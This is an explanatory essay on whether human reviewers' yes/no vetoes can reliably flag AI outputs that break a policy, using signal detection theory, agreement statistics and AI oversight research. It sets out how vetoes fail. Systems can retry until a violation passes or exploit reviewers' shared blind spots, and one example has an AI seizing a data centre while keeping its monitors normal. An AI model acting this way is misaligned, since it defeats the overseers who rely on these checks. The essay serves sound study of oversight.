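# Whether human vetoes on policy violations are a reliable coarse safety signal

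## What a veto is and how its reliability is measured

Companies that run AI systems usually have a policy, a set of written rules about what those systems may not produce. It may forbid instructions for building weapons, for example, or forbid a software agent to delete a customer's files without permission. A person who checks outputs against the policy is a reviewer. Researchers also use the terms rater, annotator and labeller, and social media companies use moderator. The reviewer decides, yes or no, whether an output breaks the policy, and a yes is called a flag. A flag is a veto if it leads the company to block the output or the training process to penalise the system for producing it.

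Once an AI system does a task better than people can, people may no longer be able to tell which of two answers is better. Some plans for overseeing such systems rest on the hope that people can still recognise and veto an answer that plainly breaks a rule. Those vetoes would provide a coarse safety signal, which separates forbidden outputs from permitted ones but doesn't measure how good the permitted ones are. The best place to test that hope is content moderation, where people have made millions of yes-or-no judgements about posts, comments and images. Interpreting that evidence requires several measures, and the two most familiar, percent correct and percent agreement, are badly misleading when violations are rare.

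### One answer, judged five ways

Suppose a parent asks an AI health assistant what to do about a small child's fever. The assistant recommends rest and fluids, says a fever starts at 37 degrees Celsius, and suggests giving the child antibiotics left over from an older brother's ear infection. The operator's policy forbids advising anyone to take prescription medicine that no doctor has prescribed for them.

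A reviewer checking this answer against the policy flags it only because of the antibiotics, and doesn't need to judge whether the rest of the advice is good.

A ranking is a judgement of which of two or more outputs is better. If this answer were compared with a second one that recommended the same antibiotics plus an adult dose of aspirin, the original would rank higher even though it breaks the policy. A ranking always puts one output first, even when every candidate is forbidden, so rankings alone cannot replace vetoes.

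A quality score has a similar problem. A reviewer might give the answer four out of ten, with credit for clarity and for the sensible advice on fluids. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the answer violated the policy or was just clumsy.

The assistant also gets the fever threshold wrong by a degree, since the usual figure is about 38 degrees. A careful reader might notice this, but the policy has no rule about thermometer readings, so the error is not grounds for a flag. An answer can also violate the policy while being correct in every detail.

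Finally, the assistant might itself have declined to discuss the antibiotics and told the parent to ring a doctor. This is a refusal, which can be useful but comes from the system under scrutiny, before any reviewer sees the exchange. If the assistant recommends antibiotics because it was poorly trained, the same training shaped its refusals, so they are not an independent check on it.

Psychologists have long studied the human judgements in this list under other names. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes three common types of task: yes/no, rating and forced-choice. A flag is a yes/no task, a quality score resembles a rating task, and a ranking of two outputs resembles a forced choice. In a forced choice, the person compares two items with each other, whereas in a yes/no task they compare one item with a mental standard. *Signal Detection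 Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the criminal trial as an everyday example of a yes/no task. The jury sees a single defendant, rather than a guilty one and an innocent one side by side, and must decide whether the evidence is enough.

The amount of evidence a person needs before saying "yes" varies, and a "yes" does not always mean that the person saw something forbidden. In airport baggage screening, for example, a screener clears or rejects each bag, often after only about six seconds with its X-ray image. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) explains that screeners reject some bags because they can see a prohibited item and others only because the contents overlap too much to rule one out. A colleague usually searches rejected bags by hand, so airports can tolerate rejections made out of doubt. A veto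 that takes effect at once gets no such check, so anyone who sets up a review process has to decide whether "I can't be sure" counts as a flag.

### Misses, false flags and the base rate

A miss is a violation that the reviewer does not flag, and a false flag is a permitted output that the reviewer flags. The number of each depends on the reviewer and on the base rate, the share of reviewed outputs that are violations.

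Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted outputs. If 300 of 100,000 outputs are violations, a base rate of 0.3%, the reviewer catches 210 violations and misses 90. The reviewer also wrongly flags 4,985 of the 99,700 permitted outputs. The precision, or share of flags that are right, is therefore 210 out of 5,195, about 4%.

In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of violations caught (the literature's "recall" or "hit rate") and f the share of permitted outputs wrongly flagged, then

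precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The low figure comes almost entirely from b. With the same 70% and 5%, precision would be 93% if half of all outputs were violations, 61% at a base rate of 10%, and 12% at 1%. (This holds the reviewer's behaviour fixed; real people change how readily they flag when violations become rare.)

Whether 4% is a bad result depends on how the operator uses the flags. If each flagged output goes to a slower and better check, the reviewer has reduced the outputs to check from 100,000 to about 5,200 and kept 70% of the violations. A flagged output is more than 13 times as likely to be a violation as one picked at random. If the operator blocks every flagged output, it also blocks 4,985 legitimate answers. If the operator uses the flags directly in training, about 24 of every 25 penalties apply to behaviour that the policy allows. The reviewer misses 90 violations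 in all three cases.

The overall share of correct judgements doesn't show any of this. The example reviewer judges 94,925 of the 100,000 outputs correctly, or about 95%, while a reviewer who flagged nothing would judge 99.7% correctly.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, requires online platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, but a filter can have high accuracy and still miss most violations. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) tested a literal reading of the term in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They ran a crude ten-keyword filter over 1.7 million comments from news sites. At least ten people had labelled each comment, and 5.9% of the comments were judged toxic by at least half of their labellers. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but it found only 33% of the toxic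 comments (its recall), and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic (its precision). Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that platforms should report precision and recall separately, because a single summary figure hides whether a platform removes too much or too little. The two figures should be reported separately for human reviewers for the same reason.

Misses are by far the hardest of these quantities to measure. To estimate precision, an auditor rechecks a sample of the flagged outputs. To estimate misses, the auditor has to search the unflagged outputs, which in the worked example contain about one violation in every thousand. Wei and colleagues aimed for an estimate within 20% of the true value, with 95% confidence. At one miss in a thousand, the usual formula for a random sample gives roughly 100,000 fresh human labels, as many as the original review. To reduce that number, they have a classifier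 sort the unflagged items by how suspicious they look, then use human labels where they are most informative. In their simulations, the best version of this method cut the labelling by up to half. The audit still takes a lot of labelling, so a company that reports how many violations its reviewers caught may well not know how many they missed.

### Agreement between reviewers

In practice, researchers have no list of the true violations, but they often have several reviewers' labels for the same items, so they report how much the reviewers agree.

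The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that reviewers label the same way. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 items and each flags 10, including 5 that both flag. They agree on those 5 and on the 985 that both pass, so raw agreement is 99%. But of the 15 items that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only 5, or a third.

Most of the 99% agreement comes from items that hardly anyone would flag. Two reviewers who each flagged 10 items at random would still agree on about 98% of them. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5% of items, so two people who agree on 90% have done worse than chance.

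Kappa is the standard correction. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement that chance would give if each reviewer kept the same overall rate of flagging. Then

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The top of the fraction is the agreement found beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that anyone could have found. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that the reviewers agree less than chance would have them do. For the two reviewers above:

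Ae = (0.01 × 0.01) + (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.9802

kappa = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

So 99% raw agreement becomes a kappa of about 0.49, roughly half of the agreement that was there to be had.

Many studies instead report alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated for any number of reviewers, even when some labels are missing. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items yes or no and agree on six. Their alpha is only 0.095. For the two reviewers with 1,000 items, alpha and kappa are practically the same.

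Kappa falls as one of the two labels becomes rare, even when raw agreement stays the same, which complicates comparisons between moderation studies. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), passing 52 and failing one, but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the agreed cases split evenly between yes and no, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

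Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports an objection by the statistician Kilem Gwet, who holds that the formula should not estimate chance agreement from the flagging rates, because they come from all the ratings and not only from guesses. The objection is reasonable, but for vetoes the rare label is the one that matters, and the drop in kappa reflects a real problem, since the two vets agreed very little on which dogs to reject. A simpler remedy is to report agreement on the rare label by itself. Kowalska and colleagues do so by doubling the number of shared rejections and dividing by the sum of both vets' rejections. This gives 22% for the vets and 50% for the two reviewers with ten flags each. A higher kappa on a balanced test set than on live traffic does not show that the first group of reviewers was better.

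A more serious problem is that high agreement doesn't show that reviewers are accurate, even after a correction for chance. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. If two reviewers flag every output that contains a swear word and nothing else, their kappa is 1, but they miss every politely worded violation. When all the reviewers in a pool tend to miss the same kind of violation, this shared blind spot raises their agreement.

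A low kappa can mislead in the other direction, by making reviewers look less able than they are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of permitted outputs, and they make errors independently. On a test set in which half the items are violations, their kappa is about 0.45. On the 100,000 outputs with 300 violations, it is about 0.03, because nearly all their flags are false and they seldom wrongly flag the same output. A manager looking at the 0.03 might conclude that the reviewers are guessing, even though they are as able as they were on the test set.

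Measuring accuracy therefore requires a reference from outside the pool of reviewers, such as an expert's considered label or a violation planted by the testers. A fair test also needs permitted items. Wixted describes a memory test in which a person sees 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" to each. The resulting score of 100% is equally consistent with an excellent memory and with no memory but a habit of saying yes. Showing a reviewer 50 planted violations and counting the flags has the same flaw unless permitted outputs are mixed in.

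### Discrimination and criterion

Percent correct combines how well a reviewer can tell violations from permitted outputs with how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging, as the example of the person who says yes to every face shows. Signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists developed it to study perception and now apply it to medical diagnosis, jury decisions and industrial inspection.

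In the theory, each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it breaks the policy. Violations give more evidence on average, but some look mild, and some permitted outputs look alarming. The amounts of evidence form two overlapping bell curves, one for permitted outputs and one, further to the right, for violations. The reviewer chooses a threshold, called the criterion, and flags any output whose evidence exceeds it. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of output apart.

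Neither quantity is directly visible, but under the theory's assumptions both follow from the catch rate h and the false-flag rate f. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

where c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two curves. A positive c belongs to a cautious reviewer who leans towards letting things pass, and a negative c to one who leans towards flagging. For the example reviewer, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.05) is −1.645. So d′ is about 2.17 and c is about 0.56: decent discrimination, with a lean towards not flagging.

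Separating the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to say yes can change the result of a comparison. Wixted compares a person who correctly identifies 84% of old faces and 84% of new ones with another who recognises 98% of old faces but also calls half of the new ones "old". The first person has a higher percent correct, 84 to 74, but both have a d′ of about 2 because they differ mainly in how readily they say "old".

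The next table keeps the example reviewer's discrimination at 2.17 and moves only the criterion, on the same 100,000 outputs with 300 violations.

| Criterion (c) | Violations caught | Permitted outputs flagged | Misses | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.56 | 95% | 30% | 15 | 29,910 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 86% | 14% | 42 | about 13,900 | 1.8% |
| 0.56 | 70% | 5% | 90 | 4,985 | 4% |
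| 1.24 | 44% | 1% | 169 | 997 | 12% |

Telling reviewers to be stricter moves them along this table to fewer misses and more false flags, and telling them to be more relaxed does the reverse. Only better discrimination reduces both. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a fall in discrimination lowers the catch rate and raises false flags, while a more cautious criterion lowers both. The catch rate alone therefore cannot show whether a reviewer has stopped seeing violations or has become reluctant to report them.

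In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to find that they read the same X-rays differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was partly because they used different criteria for calling an image positive. The remedy was for radiologists to go through all the images with a low criterion, then re-examine the positive ones with a high one.

So a reviewer who says "no" may still have noticed something. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which about 25,000 people did short visual tasks and, on a single trial, something unexpected might appear on the screen. In one experiment, 71% of those shown an extra object said they had noticed something unusual, as did about 7% of those shown none. Treated as one observer, the group had a c of 0.45, not far from the example reviewer's. In another experiment,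 people who denied noticing anything had to guess which side of the screen the object had been on. Almost 64% guessed right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Spotting a red line on a screen is very different from checking an AI's answer against a policy, but the result shows that a yes-or-no question can miss evidence that a differently framed question would recover.

Under the same assumptions, d′ also predicts how often a person shown one violation and one permitted output would correctly pick out the violation. For the example reviewer, the prediction is about 94%. Yet with the same ability to detect violations, this reviewer is right in only 4% of flags on live traffic, so a high score on a paired test is no evidence that vetoes will be precise in use.

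These calculations assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect and note that yes/no data cannot test it. If the assumptions fail, d′ changes with the criterion and no longer measures discrimination alone. Reviewers' confidence ratings, on a scale of perhaps four or six steps, can be used to check the assumptions, because each step acts as a separate criterion and together they trace the shape of the curves. This check cannot be done afterwards if the review process stores only the final yes or no.

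## The argument that people who cannot rank outputs can still veto them

The hope that people can veto what they can no longer rank combines four premises:

1. The harms that matter break rules that people can write in advance.
2. The breach shows in the output or in its context.
3. Seeing the breach takes less skill than judging quality, so people can still do it once AI systems outperform them.
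4. The remaining errors are few enough for the use that the operator makes of the flags.

All four conditions have to hold for the same output. A rule that anyone could apply doesn't help if the reviewer cannot see the breach, and a reviewer who sees nearly everything may still miss too much if a single miss would be disastrous.

### Christiano's catastrophe oracle

Paul Christiano, a researcher who later ran the Alignment Research Center, formalized the idea in 2016. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody would accept it even once, such as a self-driving car racing through a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. In his model, an AI system works through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what the system observed and did and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can show any transcript to an "oracle", which might be a quality analyst,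 and learn whether it is catastrophic. The oracle answers yes only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and people had a right to expect it to cope with the situation.

The oracle's answers are a coarse safety signal, separate from the reward for quality. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the system acts in the real world. In real use there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. The developers therefore look beforehand for situations where the system would act catastrophically, add each one to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they find no more. Nobody could search every possible situation, so Christiano suggested giving the search to a second AI system that earns a reward for each catastrophe it provokes.

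All of this depends on the oracle being right. Christiano thought a human might fill that role for weak AI systems, but that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. For a powerful system, he wanted the judge to be a combination of people and AI that was more competent than the system being trained. Relying on unaided human vetoes for superhuman systems is therefore a bolder proposal than Christiano's.

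Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, built a small version of the scheme at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. A language model continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and any sentence that introduced a new physical injury to a character counted as a "catastrophe". Contractors flagged injuries, and the researchers used the flags to train a classifier that filtered the model's sentences. The researchers explicitly assumed an oversight process able to detect catastrophes in any new example, and they chose injuries partly because non-experts would find them reasonably easy to recognise. They therefore explored what a developer can do if premises 2 and 3 are true, but did not test those premises.

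### Premise 1: people can write the rules in advance

People can often describe what they forbid more fully than what they want. In the fan-fiction project, a written document set out what counted as an injury. Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that, for quality, the contractors had a few bullet points and 30 examples. Ziegler also expected the worst failures of future systems to be a narrow subset of what those systems could do. Seizing control of a data centre while keeping its monitoring displays normal takes a specific, coherent series of actions, and a company can forbid it without a theory of good work.

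Even simple rules are hard to apply in borderline cases. Filan wondered whether the injury rule would cover a character in *Alice in Wonderland* fan fiction who turns into a mushroom. Ziegler conceded that the team's definition had been too broad, which left many ambiguous cases in the final evaluation. He would have preferred to define the true catastrophe narrowly and use a broader definition for training. A mistake near the edge of the broader definition would then let through only something dubious, because the real catastrophes would fall well inside it.

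A safety margin helps when a rule's boundary is vague, but not when nobody thought of the harm. An operator might add a general rule against "anything seriously harmful" to cover the unexpected. The reviewer would then have to predict what an output will lead to, which is the kind of judgement vetoes were supposed to make unnecessary. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore in tension, because a broader rule covers more harms but takes more skill to apply.

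### Premise 2: the breach is there to be seen

Suppose an AI system writes a brilliant essay on colonial history that contains a racial slur. A reviewer who could never have written the essay, and cannot tell whether its thesis is better than a rival's, can still identify the slur. If the policy allows slurs inside quotations, the reviewer can check the surrounding sentence.

For a software agent, the context includes the record of what it did. A comment under the forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* gives the example of an agent that has to fix a bug. The agent writes code, tests it in a closed environment and submits the change. A person then judges how good the change is and whether it does harm, for instance by adding a security hole. This reviewer can read all of the agent's actions in order, as well as the final code. If the agent deleted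 a customer's files without permission, the record would contain the deletion and no request for it.

The security hole is a harder case. It is in the code, but it may look like any other line, and it may be dangerous only in combination with a part of the program that the reviewer has not opened. Premise 2 requires the breach to be recognisable, not just present in the code.

Other breaches depend on facts that the reviewer never receives. If a doctor had prescribed the antibiotics for the feverish child, and the parent had mentioned this in an earlier conversation, the health assistant's advice would have been allowed. No reviewer, however skilled, can distinguish the two cases from the final answer alone. Operators can fix this by storing more context, though reviewers then have more to read. This does not work if the system influences what goes into the record, as in Ziegler's example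 of the data centre with the normal-looking monitors.

### Premise 3: a veto takes less skill than a ranking

Chess provides some of the best evidence for this premise, because computers have played it far better than people for years. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) observed that people cannot tell whether a superhuman decision is correct but can tell whether it breaks a simple logical rule. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning, so a chess engine should evaluate the position the same way before and after the move.

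Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Among 400,000 positions with a forced move, the score shifted by more than 0.5 in roughly 40, or about 0.01%. In other tests, rotating or mirroring a board changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. A novice can recognise these inconsistencies as mistakes.

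The novice does need a computer's help, though, because neither score looks wrong alone. The computer had to compare hundreds of thousands of pairs to find the bad ones. Passing the checks is also weak evidence of being right. Fluri and colleagues mainly used rules that only a genuine error can break, and accepted that they would find fewer errors as a result.

Ranking outputs is sometimes easier than judging which ones to veto. In chess, anyone can find out which of two engines is better by letting them play each other and counting the wins, but no person can reliably say whether a particular superhuman move was a mistake. Similarly, a software operator can often time two programs on the same inputs and prefer the faster one without learning whether either contains a dangerous flaw.

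*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, makes the best-known objection to premise 3. It presents a thought experiment in which a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. The last is a yes-or-no question about safety, the kind that is supposed to remain easy. AI systems have since produced much longer outputs, though the paper did not test the example on reviewers.

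The slur and the code differ mostly because the first case is about flagging an output and the second is about passing one. A reviewer can correctly flag an output by finding one breach, but to pass it correctly they have to be right that it contains none. Passing a two-page essay checked against a list of banned words is not much harder than flagging it, but passing a million lines of code is much harder than flagging them. Reading the code once, at one line per second for eight hours a day, would take about 35 working days, and the reviewer would still have to notice how the parts interact.

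#### With enough time, perhaps

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* partly defends this argument by claiming that, in the most important cases, people would eventually understand any particular action if they investigated it for long enough. They lack the time because AI systems take so many actions. This is most plausible for systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. The post grants that some actions could be so subtle that investigating them would use up an AI project's whole budget, and that it then makes no difference whether understanding them is impossible or only unaffordable.

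The defence makes premise 3 more believable but changes its meaning. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and the operator employs 20 reviewers for eight hours each. That leaves under six seconds per action, about what a baggage screener spends on an X-ray image. The operator could review one action in a hundred for nearly ten minutes each, but would need another way to choose them. The operator cannot infer what reviewers will flag in six seconds from what people can recognise after a week of study.

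Delay is also a problem. An agent may sit idle while it waits for approval, but a review after the action may come too late to prevent damage.

#### The 17-million-line proof

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long. At the reading speed above, one person would need about 590 working days to read it. Two days after its release, nobody had yet understood it, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), but mathematicians already knew it was correct.

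They knew because the proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the two communities certified it within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. One checker took under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

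So people who could not have judged the proof's quality could still accept it, and could have rejected a faulty one. That fits the spirit of premise 3, but a machine did nearly all the checking. It could do so because the rule "every step must follow" has an exact definition, unlike "do not give dangerous medical advice" or "do not deceive the user".

People still had to confirm that the theorem was the right one, and even that is not always easy. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this quickly, but a draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another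 famous problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions.

Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI published in October 2026 with Lean code attached. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed it did.

Even if the proof is valid, the same code may be unsafe to run, because Lean files are programs and could in theory do damage. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because such code might delete his files. The Riemann checkers likewise worked on an inert export of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the source. These precautions made it much less important to know whether the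 code was safe, so nobody had to read millions of lines to find out.

#### Keeping AI to work that people can judge

Another way to protect premise 3 is to limit what AI systems do. The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that developers should not build AI chief executives and should aim instead for simpler behaviour that people feel they can competently judge, either unaided or with conventional tools. It also proposes using human judgements as safety filters, so that a developer would deploy a system only if people working alone and people with AI assistance both judged it safe.

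This would keep reviewers' work closer to spotting a slur than to checking a million lines of code. But reviewers can feel competent when they aren't, and only tests with known violations can reveal this. A commenter on the post raises a more basic problem, which is that a system clever enough to run a company is dangerous whatever job its owners give it. Such a system could do simple work that looks fine to every reviewer and still be capable of something else entirely. The commenter would rather stop people from building systems that capable.

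The concern raised in the post about AI assistance also applies to Christiano's remedy. If people rely on an AI assistant to check that a system is safe, someone has to establish that the assistant is safe. Unaided human vetoes are attractive partly because they avoid this circularity, but they avoid it only for violations that people can see without help.

Another defence of premise 3 appeals to values. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes human values as an area where people are by definition more accurate than AI. That is a good reason to let people decide what the policy should forbid, but it doesn't show that they can tell whether a given output violates it. For example, a bank's managers decide whether its software may send customer data abroad, but they may not know whether the software is sending it.

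### Premise 4: the remaining errors are few enough

How many misses an operator can accept depends on how much damage one miss can do. Christiano later distinguished between low-stakes and high-stakes settings, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the distinction in outlining how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, so average behaviour is what matters. In a high-stakes setting, the few worst decisions matter, and even one may do unacceptable damage.

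Formally, let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before the developers can retrain it on what went wrong. Then ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before it is corrected. If one decision can lose at most £10 and retraining comes after 1,000 decisions, the system can lose at most £10,000 before it is corrected. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Given a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall relative to a well-behaved system over T decisions grows no faster than ρk√T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system keeps working.

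An operator can sometimes design a setting to be low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI research agent in an offline data centre that runs for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report and is then reset. They make the case only for a slightly superhuman system, and one of their reasons for thinking the setting low-stakes is the assumption that the system is not extremely superhuman.

When stakes are low, occasional misses are much easier to tolerate than consistent ones. The guarantee assumes a perfect objective, but an objective made of human flags omits violations that the reviewers all fail to recognize. Retraining on more flags from the same people doesn't correct those omissions. Christiano made the related point that things could go badly wrong if people understood none of the steps, even in a world where every big change had to happen in thousands of tiny steps.

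Some evidence suggests that a trained system need not copy all its teachers' errors. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own performance with correct labels. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers also cautioned that people supervising superhuman systems may make different kinds of errors than weak models do.

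#### Repeated attempts

In a high-stakes setting, a low miss rate can give false comfort. If a reviewer misses a share m of violations and a system makes n attempts, and the misses are independent, then

chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the chance that at least one violation gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. To keep the total risk over 100 attempts to 1%, the reviewer could miss only about one violation in 10,000. The example reviewer with a 30% miss rate has a 51% chance of letting at least one through in two attempts.

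Treating the reviewer's misses as independent is a simplification. Suppose the reviewer always misses one of a hundred kinds of violation and always catches the rest. A system that keeps repeating one kind, picked at random, has a 1% chance of picking the kind the reviewer misses, in which case every violation gets through. A system that tries many kinds, or learns from its rejections, can be much more likely to find that kind.

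The fan-fiction project is the best evidence that misses can be made very rare. Ziegler and colleagues treated every "unsure" label as an injury in training and set their filter to reject anything remotely suspicious. On about 100,000 fresh examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries, it missed two or three. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, yet people comparing the filtered stories with unfiltered ones liked them about equally well. A story can continue in many ways, so rejecting a good sentence does little harm. Ziegler told Filan that he would expect such strict filtering to reduce quality more in tasks with less freedom.

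Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, and at that rate 1,000 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of producing at least one miss. The count also relies on human labels, so it leaves out any injury the labellers overlooked. The researchers also paid people to find injuries that a laxer setting of the filter would let through, and these people kept finding them. With software to help, they took 26 minutes on average to find one, up from 13 before the filter's extra training.

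What the system does after a veto matters as much as how often the reviewer misses a violation. When the filter rejected a sentence, the fan-fiction system drew new ones until one passed. Ziegler pointed out that this gives the filter more chances to fail on the stories where injuries are likely. Suppose 95% of the drafts for some request are violations, and a reviewer misses 1% of them and passes every permitted draft. Out of 10,000 drafts, 95 violations and 500 permitted drafts get through. If the system keeps trying until the reviewer accepts a draft, the accepted draft is a violation about 16% of the time.

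If the operator instead shuts the system down at the first flag, a violation gets through only if the reviewer misses the first one. The chance of that is 1%, however many more the system would have attempted. But this works only if flags are rare or usually right. Only 4% of the example reviewer's flags are right, so nearly every shutdown would be a mistake.

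## Which violations people flag consistently

If vetoes are easier than rankings, people should agree more about whether an output breaks the policy than about which of two outputs is better. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, but when they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of items, their average error rate is therefore at least 10%.

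### Flags compared with finer judgements

Raw agreement can be misleading about whether reviewers are more consistent when flagging outputs or ranking them. Suppose two reviewers make the same decision about whether to flag an output 82% of the time and prefer the same output in 75% of pairs. If the order within each pair is random, chance alone gives 50% agreement on the rankings, so their kappa is 0.5. The kappa for the flags is 0.64 if each reviewer flags half of the outputs, but zero if each flags one in ten, because chance alone then gives 82% agreement.

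For *HateModerate*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected hateful and harmless posts for each of Facebook's 41 hate-speech guidelines, and reviewers then checked whether each post fitted its guideline. Raw agreement was 89.6% for the hateful posts and 91.2% for the harmless ones, but alpha was 0.52 and 0.81. A more uneven split between matches and non-matches among the hateful posts would explain their lower alpha. One person had already picked out most of the hateful posts as matches, so most of them probably did match. Software had retrieved most of the harmless posts by similarity, which probably brought in more irrelevant ones. A split of about 88 to 12 for the hateful posts and 64 to 36 for the harmless ones would produce these figures.

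A fair test would have the same people flag and rank the same outputs, correct both results for chance, and state how many of the outputs were violations. It would also control how close the ranked outputs were, because even skilled people disagree about near-ties. Two studies from 2026 come fairly close to this, though they compare flags with graded severity scores rather than rankings.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, studied AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To check their automated scoring, they asked three people to rate 80 texts, some reasoning and some final answers, on twenty safety principles from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk). A 4 or 5 counted as an unsafe flag. On average, two raters gave a final answer exactly the same score 84% of the time, and kappa for the flag was 0.68. For reasoning, the figures were 81% and 0.62. The researchers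 suggest that final answers are easier to rate because they are shorter and less noisy. If so, reviewers may also agree less on the long records of software agents.

These results don't settle whether flags or scores are more consistent. The 84% isn't corrected for chance and probably includes many easy scores of 1, since an answer about weapons, for example, rarely raises an intellectual property issue. The flags are also the scores split into two groups, so identical scores always give identical flags. Raw agreement on the flags therefore has to be at least as high as on the scores, whether or not a yes-or-no judgement is easier to make.

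*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports chance-corrected agreement among four native speakers of Punjabi who independently judged 158 song segments of about half a minute each. Kappa was 0.65 for whether a segment was toxic and 0.57 for its severity. Part of this gap is automatic, because the severity scale had a separate code for non-toxic segments, so any two people who disagreed about whether a segment was toxic also disagreed about its severity. The four agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.25, on whether the overall mood of a segment was negative, neutral or positive. Judging mood is different from judging quality, but it is similarly open-ended, and these reviewers agreed far more when they had a definition to apply.

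Agreement between reviewers may depend more on good definitions than on a yes-or-no format. In *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reviewers chose among four ways to handle a request to an AI assistant or the assistant's proposed answer: allow it, add a warning, check something first, or refuse. They followed written rules and worked in pairs drawn from a pool of five. On 27,819 judgements, they agreed 85.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.755. On the fine distinction between warning and checking first, kappa was 0.82. The rules defined that distinction carefully: a warning is for a hazard that the evidence establishes, such as visible flames, and a check is for a fact not yet verified, such as the type of a fire extinguisher with an illegible label.

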